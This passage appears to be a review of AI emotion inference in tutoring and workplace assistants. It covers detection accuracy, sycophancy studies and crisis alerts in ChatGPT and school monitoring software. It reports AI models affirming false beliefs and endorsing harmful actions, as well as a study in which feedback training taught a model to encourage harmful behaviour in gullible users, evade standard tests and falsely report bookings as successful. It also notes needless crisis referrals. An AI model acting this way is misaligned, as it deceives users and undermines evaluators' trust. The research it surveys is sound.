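MathBuddy detected nearly every negative moment, but only by labeling far too many moments negative. Students disagreed with 43% of the negative labels it passed to its tutor. The main cause was a rule that let any hint of emotion override "neutral". The true error rate may be higher, because participants started from the system's labels and people tend to leave plausible labels unchanged.

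### Tests of language models against the writer's own account

Most public tests of emotion in text use readers' labels. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, instead asked 123 US social media users to label 729 of their own posts, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Other people then labelled the same posts, as did five language models. The researchers scored them by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

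F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

When labelling the emotions that authors had chosen for their own posts, the language models together scored 0.40 averaged over the emotions, where 1 is perfect. Readers of the same age group, gender and race as the author scored 0.32, and those who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28. Both models and readers did well when the author wrote "happy" or "thank you". They did badly on posts such as one that simply introduced a pet dove, a post the owner had labelled with love, excitement and optimism. Some authors chose "neutral" for posts that sounded emotional.

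The models in that study are old, and newer ones probably infer emotion more accurately. But no model can detect a feeling from text that contains no sign of it. The people who wrote the posts also labelled the emotions they thought their posts expressed, which should be easier to detect than what they privately felt.

Newer models have scored well on texts explicitly about feelings. Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026), in *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, used GPT-5 to estimate how US service workers had rated their own mood. Its estimates correlated with the workers' ratings at 0.67 for valence and 0.55 for arousal, where 1 would be a perfect match. However, the workers were answering "How are you feeling?", and nearly half of the entries were just lists of feeling words. Few people write that way to a spreadsheet assistant. The strong result for arousal also came largely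 from workers whose earlier ratings GPT-5 had been given.

The same competition asked teams to forecast how each worker's mood would change next. Hryhoryeva and colleagues got their best results by using only previous ratings and not the text. This may be partly because someone at the top of the scale can only stay there or go down. Even so, a discouraged message today is weak evidence of how a worker will feel next week.

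In a study closer to workplace monitoring, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to score transcripts of spoken diaries from 279 Korean call-centre workers (*Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures*). Background information, including personality and symptoms of depression, explained 13% of the variation in daily stress ratings. Adding GPT-5.2's scores raised this to 30%. That is a large improvement for research, but it reduced the average error only from 1.6 to 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The workers had also been asked to describe their mood and stress.

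The model gave almost the same scores when it processed a diary again, but those scores could still be wrong. Some apparent errors came from the questionnaire used to check its predictions. When three experts reviewed cases in which the model predicted high stress but the questionnaire didn't show it, 53% of the causes they named were weaknesses in the questionnaire. For the cases of high stress that the model missed, they blamed the model half the time.

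Average accuracy is also a poor guide to accuracy for any one employee. In *Estimating Longitudinal Changes in Workday Happiness From Daily Report Texts Among Employees*, Hayashi, Ito and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to estimate the happiness of 11 employees from their daily reports. The correlation with the employees' own ratings ranged from −0.05 for one person to 0.81 for another. The employee at −0.05 often used the phrase "A nice day that...", whatever the day had been like. Another rated every day 8 out of 10, while the model's estimates went up and down. An employer would have to collect employees' own ratings to find out whose happiness the software estimates poorly, and those ratings would make the software largely unnecessary.

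### Groups that software may misread

Some errors recur for the same person because they come from how that person speaks, writes or moves. In the multi-country video experiment, many facial expressions in Japan were subtler than those in North America and Europe. A detector tuned to American faces could therefore misread a frustrated Japanese pupil as calm all year. Li and colleagues' readers were also less accurate with authors unlike themselves, which suggests that people who label training data may pass their own misreadings on to a detector.

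When Li and colleagues added the writer's age, gender and race to the model's instructions, accuracy improved by a statistically detectable but very small amount. To use this method, a school would have to give the tutor sensitive information about every pupil for almost no gain in accuracy.

Language habits cause similar problems. Korean speakers often leave out "I", so Jeong and colleagues had to adapt their instructions before GPT-5.2 could score how much workers talked about themselves. A pupil writing in a second language may sound blunt because they don't know a softer phrase, and a classifier trained on standard English may misread an ordinary expression in another dialect. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025), a competition to detect emotion in text, focused on languages with little data. That is useful, but it doesn't test how well software detects emotion in English written by a Hausa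 speaker.

There is less evidence on accuracy for autistic users and people with voice conditions. Kar and colleagues included neurodivergent people in the images they used to test MathBuddy's face detector, but reported only an overall accuracy of 76%. A detector could reach that figure while misclassifying the emotions of most of the autistic people in the test. Voice software that relies on pitch and pauses will obviously have trouble with a stammer, or with hoarseness like that of the Kaiser employee who struggled with empathy scoring. Zhang and colleagues don't break down the PyTutor results by group either, so nobody knows whether the models inferred the community college students' emotions as accurately as the others'.

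### Confidence

A pupil who writes "maybe 12?" could be unsure of the answer, or could be sure and trying not to show off. Another might write "It's 12" as a blind guess. A tutor that reads only the wording can therefore misjudge both how certain the pupil is and whether the answer is correct.

Software doesn't even measure hedging consistently. Jeong and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.33 between GPT-5.2's scores for tentative language and those from a standard word-counting program. Workers whose language GPT-5.2 scored as more tentative also tended to get higher anxiety scores (a correlation of 0.65). A tutoring assistant that detects hesitation may therefore be detecting anxiety, and explaining more physics won't help a pupil who understands it but hates speaking aloud.

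A language model's guess about what a pupil knows is not a good substitute for checking. Vanacore and colleagues cite evidence that AI tutors struggle to infer this, both at the start of a session and as it continues. If a tutor asks pupils how sure they are before marking each answer, it doesn't have to guess their certainty from a "maybe", although pupils may still misstate it.

### What this accuracy is good enough for

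Assistants can currently infer emotion accurately enough to make small changes of tone, because a pupil can ignore a misplaced kind sentence. Frequent errors can still do harm, since some students in the AutoTutor trial did worse with emotional support they didn't need. The assistant should therefore respond lightly, and mostly to feelings the user has put into words. It also needs to respond well when it reads a feeling correctly. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) tested nine leading models and found that those best at recognising emotion often failed to stay empathetic through a conversation.

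Group averages can support slightly stronger conclusions than individual readings. If a detector labels half a class as confused during one lesson, the teacher has a reason to look at that lesson again. Averaging reduces random errors, but not errors that all go the same way, such as MathBuddy's tendency to label neutral students as negative. Comparing two lessons with the same class is therefore safer than comparing two different classes.

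None of these results would justify using an inferred emotion to choose a pupil's maths group or decide whether to promote an employee. The software may work well for one person and not at all for another. Even a good crisis detector will produce many false alarms, because crises are so rare.

Zhang and colleagues prohibit using their scores in high-stakes decisions without human review. That is sensible, but a reviewer who only reads the same messages may not help, since the human readers in Li and colleagues' study did worse than the language models. A useful review would have to include a conversation with the pupil or employee.

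## Whether attention to feelings makes assistants less truthful

An assistant that recognises a pupil is discouraged can make things worse by telling the pupil that a wrong answer is right. The best-known evidence for this risk is a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which five language models made more mistakes after training to sound friendlier. Other researchers dispute how much of the increase came from warmth. Tests of 2026 models suggest that an assistant can be both kind and accurate, but many models still give in when a user keeps pushing.

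### Training five models to be warm

The researchers took 1,617 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal wording and validation, but to keep the facts and meaning the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o itself. Two passes through the data made all five much warmer, on a measure that compares how likely a text is to follow words such as "My friend said" with how likely it is to follow words such as "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

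Each original model and its warm version then answered questions with checkable answers, 500 from each of three sets and 125 from a fourth about conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the set. The warm versions did worse on all four.

| Type of question | Average rise in errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
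| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

Overall, the error rate rose by 7.43 percentage points. The study's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points. That is larger than any of these averages, so it probably refers to particular models or harder versions of the questions. Even a rise of 7.43 points matters for models that started with few errors. Relative to the starting error rate on each set, errors rose by 60% on average.

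Some of the mistakes were evasions. The press release *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) quotes a warm model that mentioned "lots of differing opinions out there" instead of confirming the Moon landings. The original model confirmed them. In another example from Ibrahim and colleagues, a warm model suggested that coughing can bring relief during a heart attack, a myth that most models reject.

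The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. The gap between the warm and original models widened from 7.43 to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and narrowed to 5.24 points when the user sounded admiring or deferential towards the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers added a false belief to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both the warm and original models then made more errors, but the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher. The gap was 12.1 points when the message also contained an emotion, compared with 6.8 in the same analysis when it contained neither a false belief nor an emotion. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false belief. A pupil who enters a wrong answer and writes "I'm just stupid" gives a tutoring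 assistant both a false belief and a sad remark.

Retraining can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and school maths, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 6.99 points. Since the warm models could still do school maths, a warm tutor may well solve an equation correctly, but it might still mislead a pupil who has solved it wrongly.

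In the most important check, the researchers rewrote the same conversations in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral ("cold") style and trained three of the models on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. This suggests that warmth caused the warm models' additional errors, although warm and cold replies may differ in other ways too.

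The researchers also tried telling the same three models to be warm, without retraining them. The effect was smaller and less consistent, but when users stated false beliefs, Qwen-32b still lost up to 14 points and Llama-70b up to 12. A school that only adds "be warm and encouraging" to its tutor's instructions should therefore check how the tutor handles wrong answers.

### What the study leaves open

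The study tested a friendly style applied to every reply. None of the models had an emotion detector or instructions to work out how the user felt. The results are therefore a warning about assistants that are always warm, but weaker evidence about an assistant that notices a feeling and changes only its pace. The effect of sadness is the most relevant result for emotion inference, because the user's feelings affected whether the answer was right. But sadness widened the accuracy gap between the warm and original models, which doesn't show that recognising sadness is harmful without warmth training.

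Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks before or after each of 1,664 questions. In one example, a student has spent hours on a maths problem and feels stupid. They tested two small models, each in its original form and in two retrained versions.

With the emotional remarks, all six versions of the models gave sycophantic answers slightly less often and did better on a test of honesty under pressure. However, the models had little room to get more sycophantic, since they gave the sycophantic answer around nine times in ten even without the remarks. Maths accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points in five of the six versions and rose in the other.

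Medical reasoning declined more. The original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, and it sometimes directed people to crisis support without answering their medical question. So a user's emotion can make an assistant less useful even when the assistant doesn't flatter them. A tutor with the same fault might respond to "I'm just stupid" by giving the student a helpline number without helping with the algebra.

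Shi and colleagues also question whether warmth caused the original errors. They trained three small models on 15,870 ChatGPT conversations, with unaltered replies in one version and warm rewrites in the other. Training on the unaltered replies lowered scores about as much as training on the warm ones, or more. For example, a DeepSeek model's score on school maths fell from 82% to 55% with the unaltered replies and to 59% with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues blame the mismatch between long chats and short test questions.

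This is hard to reconcile with the cold training, which did little harm using conversations from the same source. The cold experiment used larger models, about a tenth as many conversations, and replies rewritten by GPT-4o. Any of these differences could matter. In the warmth study, the smallest model was also the only one to lose general knowledge. Some of the harm that appears to come from warmth in small models may therefore come from retraining itself, but the cold training is still good evidence that warmth contributes to the harm in larger ones.

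Shi and colleagues' own results still suggest that constant warmth makes a model more likely to go along with something false. When they trained models on examples closer to the test questions, the three warm models lost little on most tests, but they lost 23, 9 and 13 points on the test of honesty under pressure. Models trained to vary their tone with the type of question did better on that test. One gained 20 points, and the other two lost 8 and 6.

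### How comfort turns into agreement

People often soften difficult truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that language models learn this from human conversations, where friendly phrases and agreement often occur together. Training a model to use more friendly phrases could then also make it agree more, even if every training example is accurate. They haven't tested this explanation, but it fits the result for sadness, because people may be especially reluctant to contradict someone who is upset.

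Training on user approval can also make assistants less truthful. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually have it write many replies, score them and adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. If the score depends partly on whether people like a reply, this training can favor replies that tell people what they want to hear.

GPT-4o became more sycophantic after an update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the model's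 memory of a user made the sycophancy worse.

OpenAI's pre-release checks had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions. A school that chooses a tutor by asking pupils which they prefer could make the same mistake, because a pupil may not know that the tutor has approved a wrong answer.

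Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this kind of training under controlled conditions. They had a small Llama model talk to users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies. After each round, they trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In another setting, it had to book tickets with a faulty tool. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

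The researchers then repeated the therapy-style experiment with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement, and described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users' harmful behaviour and to give everyone else sensible advice. It could still identify these users when the researchers left out the explicit descriptions. Standard sycophancy tests showed no difference from the original model, presumably because they contained too few of the cues that triggered the harmful encouragement.

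An assistant that infers emotions and is trained on user approval could learn to mislead the users who prefer reassurance, which is probably the strongest reason to worry about combining the two. A tutor trained on pupils' ratings could learn that discouraged pupils give high ratings to "You basically had it!" and that confident pupils don't mind a correction. It would then mark honestly most of the time but mislead the pupils who most needed accurate feedback, and its average accuracy would barely change.

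Removing the worst conversations from the training data stopped the booking assistant from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the assistant started talking users out of travelling. All of these users were simulated, and real people might rate the replies differently. Still, models of up to 27 billion parameters produced similar results, and the GPT-4o update suggests that approval from real users can also push a model towards flattery.

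### Tutors that confirm wrong answers

A pupil can also influence a tutor just by suggesting an answer. Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, gave five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions, many of them from school and university subjects. Sometimes he added a student's unemotional guess, such as "Is it C?", or had the student hesitate between two options.

Accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned a wrong answer, and rose by about as much when the student mentioned the right one. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, was the most affected. It switched to the answer the student mentioned on 18.8% of questions, compared with 6.2% for GPT-4.1 and 4.4% for the older GPT-4o. On one question, GPT-4.1-nano originally gave the correct answer a probability of 64% and a wrong answer 21%. When the student suggested that wrong answer, its probability rose to 99%.

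Arvin points out that this is unfair to weaker students, who are more likely to suggest wrong answers and have them repeated back. The test was limited because the models could reply only with a letter, so they couldn't explain or ask for the student's reasoning. All five models are also old by now.

For a newer test, described in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) created 360 misconceptions in six subjects, including maths, physics and economics. In each conversation, a student states a misconception, the tutor responds, and the student pushes back. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each endorsed or blurred the misconception in about 14% of their replies to the pushback, though the rate depended on how the student pushed.

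| What the student does | GPT-5.2 gives in | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives in |
|---|---|---|
| Uses advanced terms that don't fit the lesson | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Cites an authority, such as class notes | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asks the tutor not to say they are wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

Of the kinds of pressure tested, a student's plea not to be told they are wrong most resembles the discouraged pupil's message. It worked best on GPT-5.2 and worst on Claude, so a school can't assume that one model's result applies to another. Every student in the test applied pressure, so the figures don't show how much more often the tutors gave in than they would in an ordinary lesson.

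Kasneci and Kasneci also varied how sure the students sounded, but assertive wording had no consistent effect. GPT-5.2 gave in to appeals to authority at almost the same rate whether the student was tentative or assertive. When students used advanced terms, Claude gave in to 27% of the most tentative students and 14% of the most assertive. Arvin's students also sounded unsure, and the models still switched to their suggestions. A tutor therefore can't avoid sycophancy just by being stricter with students who sound confident.

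The true rate of giving in may be higher than 14%, because polite corrections and polite surrenders can be hard to tell apart, even for a capable model. Two language models judged the replies, and the researchers settled their 530 disagreements, siding with the stricter judge in 520. GPT-5.2, one of the judges, found no sycophantic replies among its own. The researchers also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and found that 10 were sycophantic. If that proportion held for all the replies that passed, the overall rate would be above 20%.

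### Praise and agreement at work

An employee may want approval for a plan or draft as much as a pupil wants it for an answer, but a plan or draft often has no answer key. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1, in 500 conversations about everyday problems in six areas, including work and careers. A language model played the user and reacted to each reply over five messages. In one conversation, an employee anxious about a performance review presses the assistant to justify manipulating data from a product test.

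The test counts several kinds of sycophancy that matter at work, including giving praise or blame that goes beyond the evidence and hiding bad news. Suppose a team lead drafts a complaint claiming, without proof, that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. An assistant fails if it opens with "the draft looks good" and mentions the missing proof among minor edits. It also fails if it first says the claim is unproven but then accepts it because the team lead insists.

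In the conversations designed to test sycophancy, failure rates ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The most common failure was giving up a well-supported position under pressure, which happened in 33% of these conversations on average. The models gave disproportionate praise or blame in 16%. About 94% of the failures came after the assistant's first reply, so an employer that tests an assistant with single questions would miss most of them.

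An employer can't use these rates to estimate how often its own assistant will flatter staff, because the rates combine all six areas of life and the researchers usually chose scenarios in which another model had already failed. But the scenarios resemble real requests, and the results make it hard to argue that newer models no longer have the problem.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined what they call social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions or self-image. An assistant can do this even while contradicting what the user literally said. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant answers "You did what's right for you", it disagrees with the statement but still tells the person what they may want to hear.

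The researchers tested 11 models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest actions described in a third set. Some of these actions could easily happen at work, such as lying about when documents were sent or copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

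Cheng and colleagues then studied the effect on people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more likely to want to use it again. An employee who asks an assistant whether an angry email to a colleague is fair could likewise come away more certain of being right and more attached to the assistant.

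The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants tended to interpret neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people less sure they were in the right. The comparison is still useful for understanding an employee's working relationships, because an honest colleague would sometimes disapprove.

### Whether an assistant can be both kind and accurate

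In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of tone and agreement separately. About 800 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done, in either a warm or a neutral style. Endorsement made people feel more in the right, but style did not significantly affect that feeling or their willingness to repair the relationship. The harm came from the endorsement, so making a sycophantic assistant sound colder would not remove it.

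Pulipaka and colleagues provide more evidence that the two can be separated, because they scored coldness as well as sycophancy. An assistant counted as cold if it ignored or misrepresented the feelings the user had shared, or overrode the user's choices. They compared an ordinary set of instructions with one that put accuracy first and one that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. The table gives the failure rates for two of the models.

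| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Telling a model to put accuracy first greatly reduced sycophancy, but the model often stopped acknowledging what the user had said about their feelings. Asking for both accuracy and warmth avoided this problem and still cut sycophancy by more than half in both models. The effect was similar in the two other models tested this way. A developer who measured only sycophancy would choose the accuracy-first version and might not notice that it often failed to acknowledge users' feelings.

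All four models were still more sycophantic with the balanced instructions than with the accuracy-first ones, so some of the trade-off remained. Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted the balanced instructions by hand to do well on their own test, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. They present the improvement as an example of what targeted instructions can achieve, which seems fair.

Shi and colleagues found something similar with an older model, GPT-4o-mini. Its accuracy on school maths fell from 91.5% to 84.6% as they gave it increasingly warm instructions. Telling it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts kept its maths score within about a point of the original. But none of their instructions fixed its sycophancy. Even with the best ones, it gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time on a forced-choice test. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models to be warm and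 accurate together, but their study did not test this.

What this means for a tutor is easiest to see in a particular problem. Suppose the pupil is solving 2(x + 3) = 16 and writes:

2x + 3 = 16  
2x = 13  
x = 6.5

The pupil has forgotten to multiply the 3 by 2. The first line should be 2x + 6 = 16, which gives x = 5. The two steps after the mistake are correct. This is the pupil's fifth attempt, sent with the message "I'm just stupid".

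A sycophantic tutor might reply, "You're not stupid at all! 6.5 is basically right, and you clearly understand this." This reply uses a false statement about the maths to reassure the pupil, though it may sound brave because it contradicts the pupil's insult to themselves. The pupil will probably make the same mistake on the next problem. When a teacher marks it wrong, the earlier praise will be worthless, and the pupil may have less reason to believe the tutor next time.

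A cold tutor might reply, "Incorrect. Multiply both terms in the bracket by 2." This is accurate and might be enough for a pupil in a good mood. But a bare "incorrect" leaves this pupil still blaming their own stupidity. The reply also gives away the step the pupil could have found with a smaller hint.

A kind and correct reply could be, "6.5 isn't right yet, but your last two steps are. The slip is in the first line, and lots of people make it. What does the 2 outside the bracket multiply?" The verdict is the same as the cold tutor's, and the encouragement is true and can be checked against the pupil's own working. The tutor doesn't claim that the pupil is good at maths, which it can't know from one problem. The pupil still has to find the correction.

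The pupil might then write, "Please don't tell me it's wrong again." The tutor is most likely to give in at this point, since most of the failures in Pulipaka and colleagues' test came after the first reply. It can acknowledge that five attempts are exhausting and suggest putting 6.5 back into the equation. Adding 3 gives 9.5, and doubling that gives 19 instead of 16, so the pupil can see that the answer is wrong without taking the tutor's word for it.

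## When an assistant should act on signs of distress

If a pupil tells a tutoring assistant that they want to die, it should do more than offer the kind correction and smaller hint that would be enough for a pupil upset about brackets. Most people who argue about emotion inference agree that the assistant should respond, including many who would ban schools and employers from inferring emotions. The pupil's life may be at risk, and someone in a crisis may be unable to look for help. The usual objections to inferring emotions are also weaker here, because the pupil has stated the feeling and a reply with a helpline number gives the school no new power over them. Some bans on emotion inference include safety exceptions for similar reasons.

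People agree much less about software that searches for distress and reports it. The digital rights group EFF opposes the monitoring systems used in many US schools and argues that no comprehensive or independent study has linked them to safer students. School officials reply that the systems have identified students who were about to hurt themselves. Even people who accept some monitoring disagree about how strong the signs must be, how to respond and who should be told. These answers depend on each other, since a sign too weak to justify calling a parent may still justify asking the student a question.

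### How general-purpose assistants handle distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among a billion weekly users, that would be 1.5 million people. The company warns that its estimates may change considerably because such rare conversations are hard to detect and count.

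OpenAI relies first on the model's own reply. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal replies, rated the model's replies or advised on the approach. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader found that the updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77%. This score measures how often the model follows OpenAI's guidelines, which some experts might dispute, since clinicians who rated replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

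Signs of danger can also build up over several chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when they bear on a serious safety concern. In tests that spread the signs over several conversations, the notes and related training improved safe responses to suicide and self-harm by 39%. The notes are an exception to the rule that an assistant should respond to emotion without recording it. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes, which could make ChatGPT respond too cautiously to someone who is fine.

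Anthropic uses a separate classifier in its consumer app to scan conversations with Claude. If the classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, the app shows a banner with helplines for the user's country. The classifier also responds to fiction about suicide and, according to Anthropic's published protocol, to people who ask how to help someone else. This low threshold is reasonable when the only result is a banner, which a novelist can ignore. The protocol doesn't mention routinely notifying family, schools or employers. It describes the classifier only for the consumer app, so a school that buys a tutor built on Claude should ask whether the tutor has one.

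OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a way to alert someone else when a user may be at serious risk of self-harm. An adult user can nominate a contact, who must accept. If software detects a serious risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then assess the situation, aiming to finish in under an hour, and decide whether to send a notice. The notice gives the general reason for concern but leaves out the chat.

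Parents of teenagers can also receive alerts if the family has linked its accounts. OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish announcement of its parental controls, explains that staff review possible cases before contacting a parent. OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false alarms, which it considers better than staying silent. In August 2026 it added alerts about eating disorders, announced in its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

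These alerts may miss a first crisis. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers at the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and posed as teenagers in crisis for up to an hour. They explicitly mentioned suicide, self-harm or disordered eating within the first few exchanges, but no parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after a family links its accounts. Some test accounts had been linked for longer, so the delay can't explain every missed alert.

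On another account, testers sent 450 prompts over several weeks, including 251 that child psychiatrists had judged to call for crisis resources. The parent received two alerts. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a message. The whole assessment produced only four alerts, which is too few to establish this, but a parent who receives no alert shouldn't assume that all is well.

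The group also found that, on 201 prompts that called for crisis help, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% before the launch of the teen version to 23% after it. The share that ended with a question fell from 28% to 2%, although a clinician would often ask "Are you safe right now?" first. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed them. A teenager who keeps getting irrelevant referrals may stop reading them.

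### Software that alerts schools

Many US schools monitor what students write on school accounts and devices, using products such as Gaggle, Lightspeed Alert and GoGuardian Beacon. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell such products. Ten reported using AI to flag students' activity, but only six reported having a human team to check the flags. Twelve monitored students around the clock, and two offered crisis response by staff who could call the police at their own discretion.

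School monitoring now covers students' conversations with AI. Klein (2026), in *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology*, reports that the monitoring company Securly analyzed nearly 1.2 million interactions and classed about 2% as potentially unsafe, compared with 0.4% of internet searches. The rate may be higher because students confide more in chatbots than in search engines, or because the newer detector makes more mistakes. Securly's chief executive thought it was too early to tell.

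One student asked an AI system to help write an email telling their mother about suicidal thoughts. Securly revealed the student's identity to district officials. The school had good reason to make sure the student was safe, but the student was already trying to tell someone, and an assistant could have helped them finish the email.

The table gives figures for three districts. The first two come from *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), and the third comes from *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* (Associated Press).

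| District | Gaggle alerts | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | More than 1,200 in ten months | School officials judged almost two-thirds to be nonissues. Over 200 were false alarms about homework. |
| Polk County, Florida | Nearly 500 in four years | The alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. |
| Vancouver, Washington | Alerts about nearly 2,200 students in a year | This was about 10% of all students, and about a quarter of those at one arts school. |

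These alerts cover violence and other dangers as well as distress, and the districts may count them differently. Polk County has more than 100,000 students, and its safety programme received about one alert a year for every 800 of them. In Vancouver the software flagged one student in ten, so the two districts are very unlikely to be using the same threshold.

Officials in Lawrence say that the monitoring software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A counsellor in Vancouver told the Associated Press that even a false alarm lets her meet a student she doesn't know. Outsiders can't easily weigh these benefits because the companies keep their false-alarm rates private. K-12 Dive reports that the research organisation RAND advised districts to tell families about the monitoring and to track what happens to students after an alert.

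The harm often comes from how people respond to an alert. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old over an offensive joke that Gaggle had flagged, and she spent a night in jail. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended. The joke was about violence, but an alert about self-harm can also lead to force. A civil rights lawyer told Lurye that many children remember involuntary psychiatric examination as traumatic and damaging. Stored records are also a risk. The Associated Press's *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance* reports that reporters who made a records request accidentally got access to almost 3,500 sensitive student documents that had no password protection.

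### Why most alerts about a rare crisis are wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if very few people are in crisis. Suppose 20 of a school system's 10,000 students are in crisis, and its detector flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of the other students (its specificity). It would flag 18 students who are in crisis and about 100 who are not.

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
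|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | about 100 | about 118 |
| Not flagged | 2 | about 9,880 | about 9,882 |

The chance that a flagged student is really in crisis is therefore:

18 ÷ (18 + 100) ≈ 0.15

About 15% of the alerts are correct, even though the detector classifies 99% of the students correctly. OpenAI makes the same point using a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test for it may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

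Repeated checks add false alarms. If the detector checked every student weekly for a 36-week school year, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 30% of the healthy students at least once. But the errors would cluster on certain students, such as those who write dark fiction. At the Vancouver arts school, a student had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene.

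The school could set a higher threshold. If the detector then caught 60% of the real cases and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the other students, it would produce 12 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, but it would miss eight students in crisis instead of two. The right threshold depends on what happens to the people the detector flags.

### Choosing an action that fits the odds

At 15%, the school takes the same action with five or six healthy students for every one it reaches in a crisis. If p is the chance that an alert is right, B is the benefit of acting on a real crisis and C is the harm of acting on a false alarm, the action is worth taking when:

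p × B > (1 − p) × C

If 18 of 118 flagged students are in crisis, or about 15%, the benefit of acting for a student in crisis has to be more than about five and a half times the harm to a student who isn't. Offering help in the chat easily meets this standard, because about 100 students would see a question or a helpline number they didn't need, and 18 in crisis would get an offer of help. Sending police to all 118 homes would almost certainly not meet it, because a visit could frighten or injure a healthy child and might not be the best help for one in crisis.

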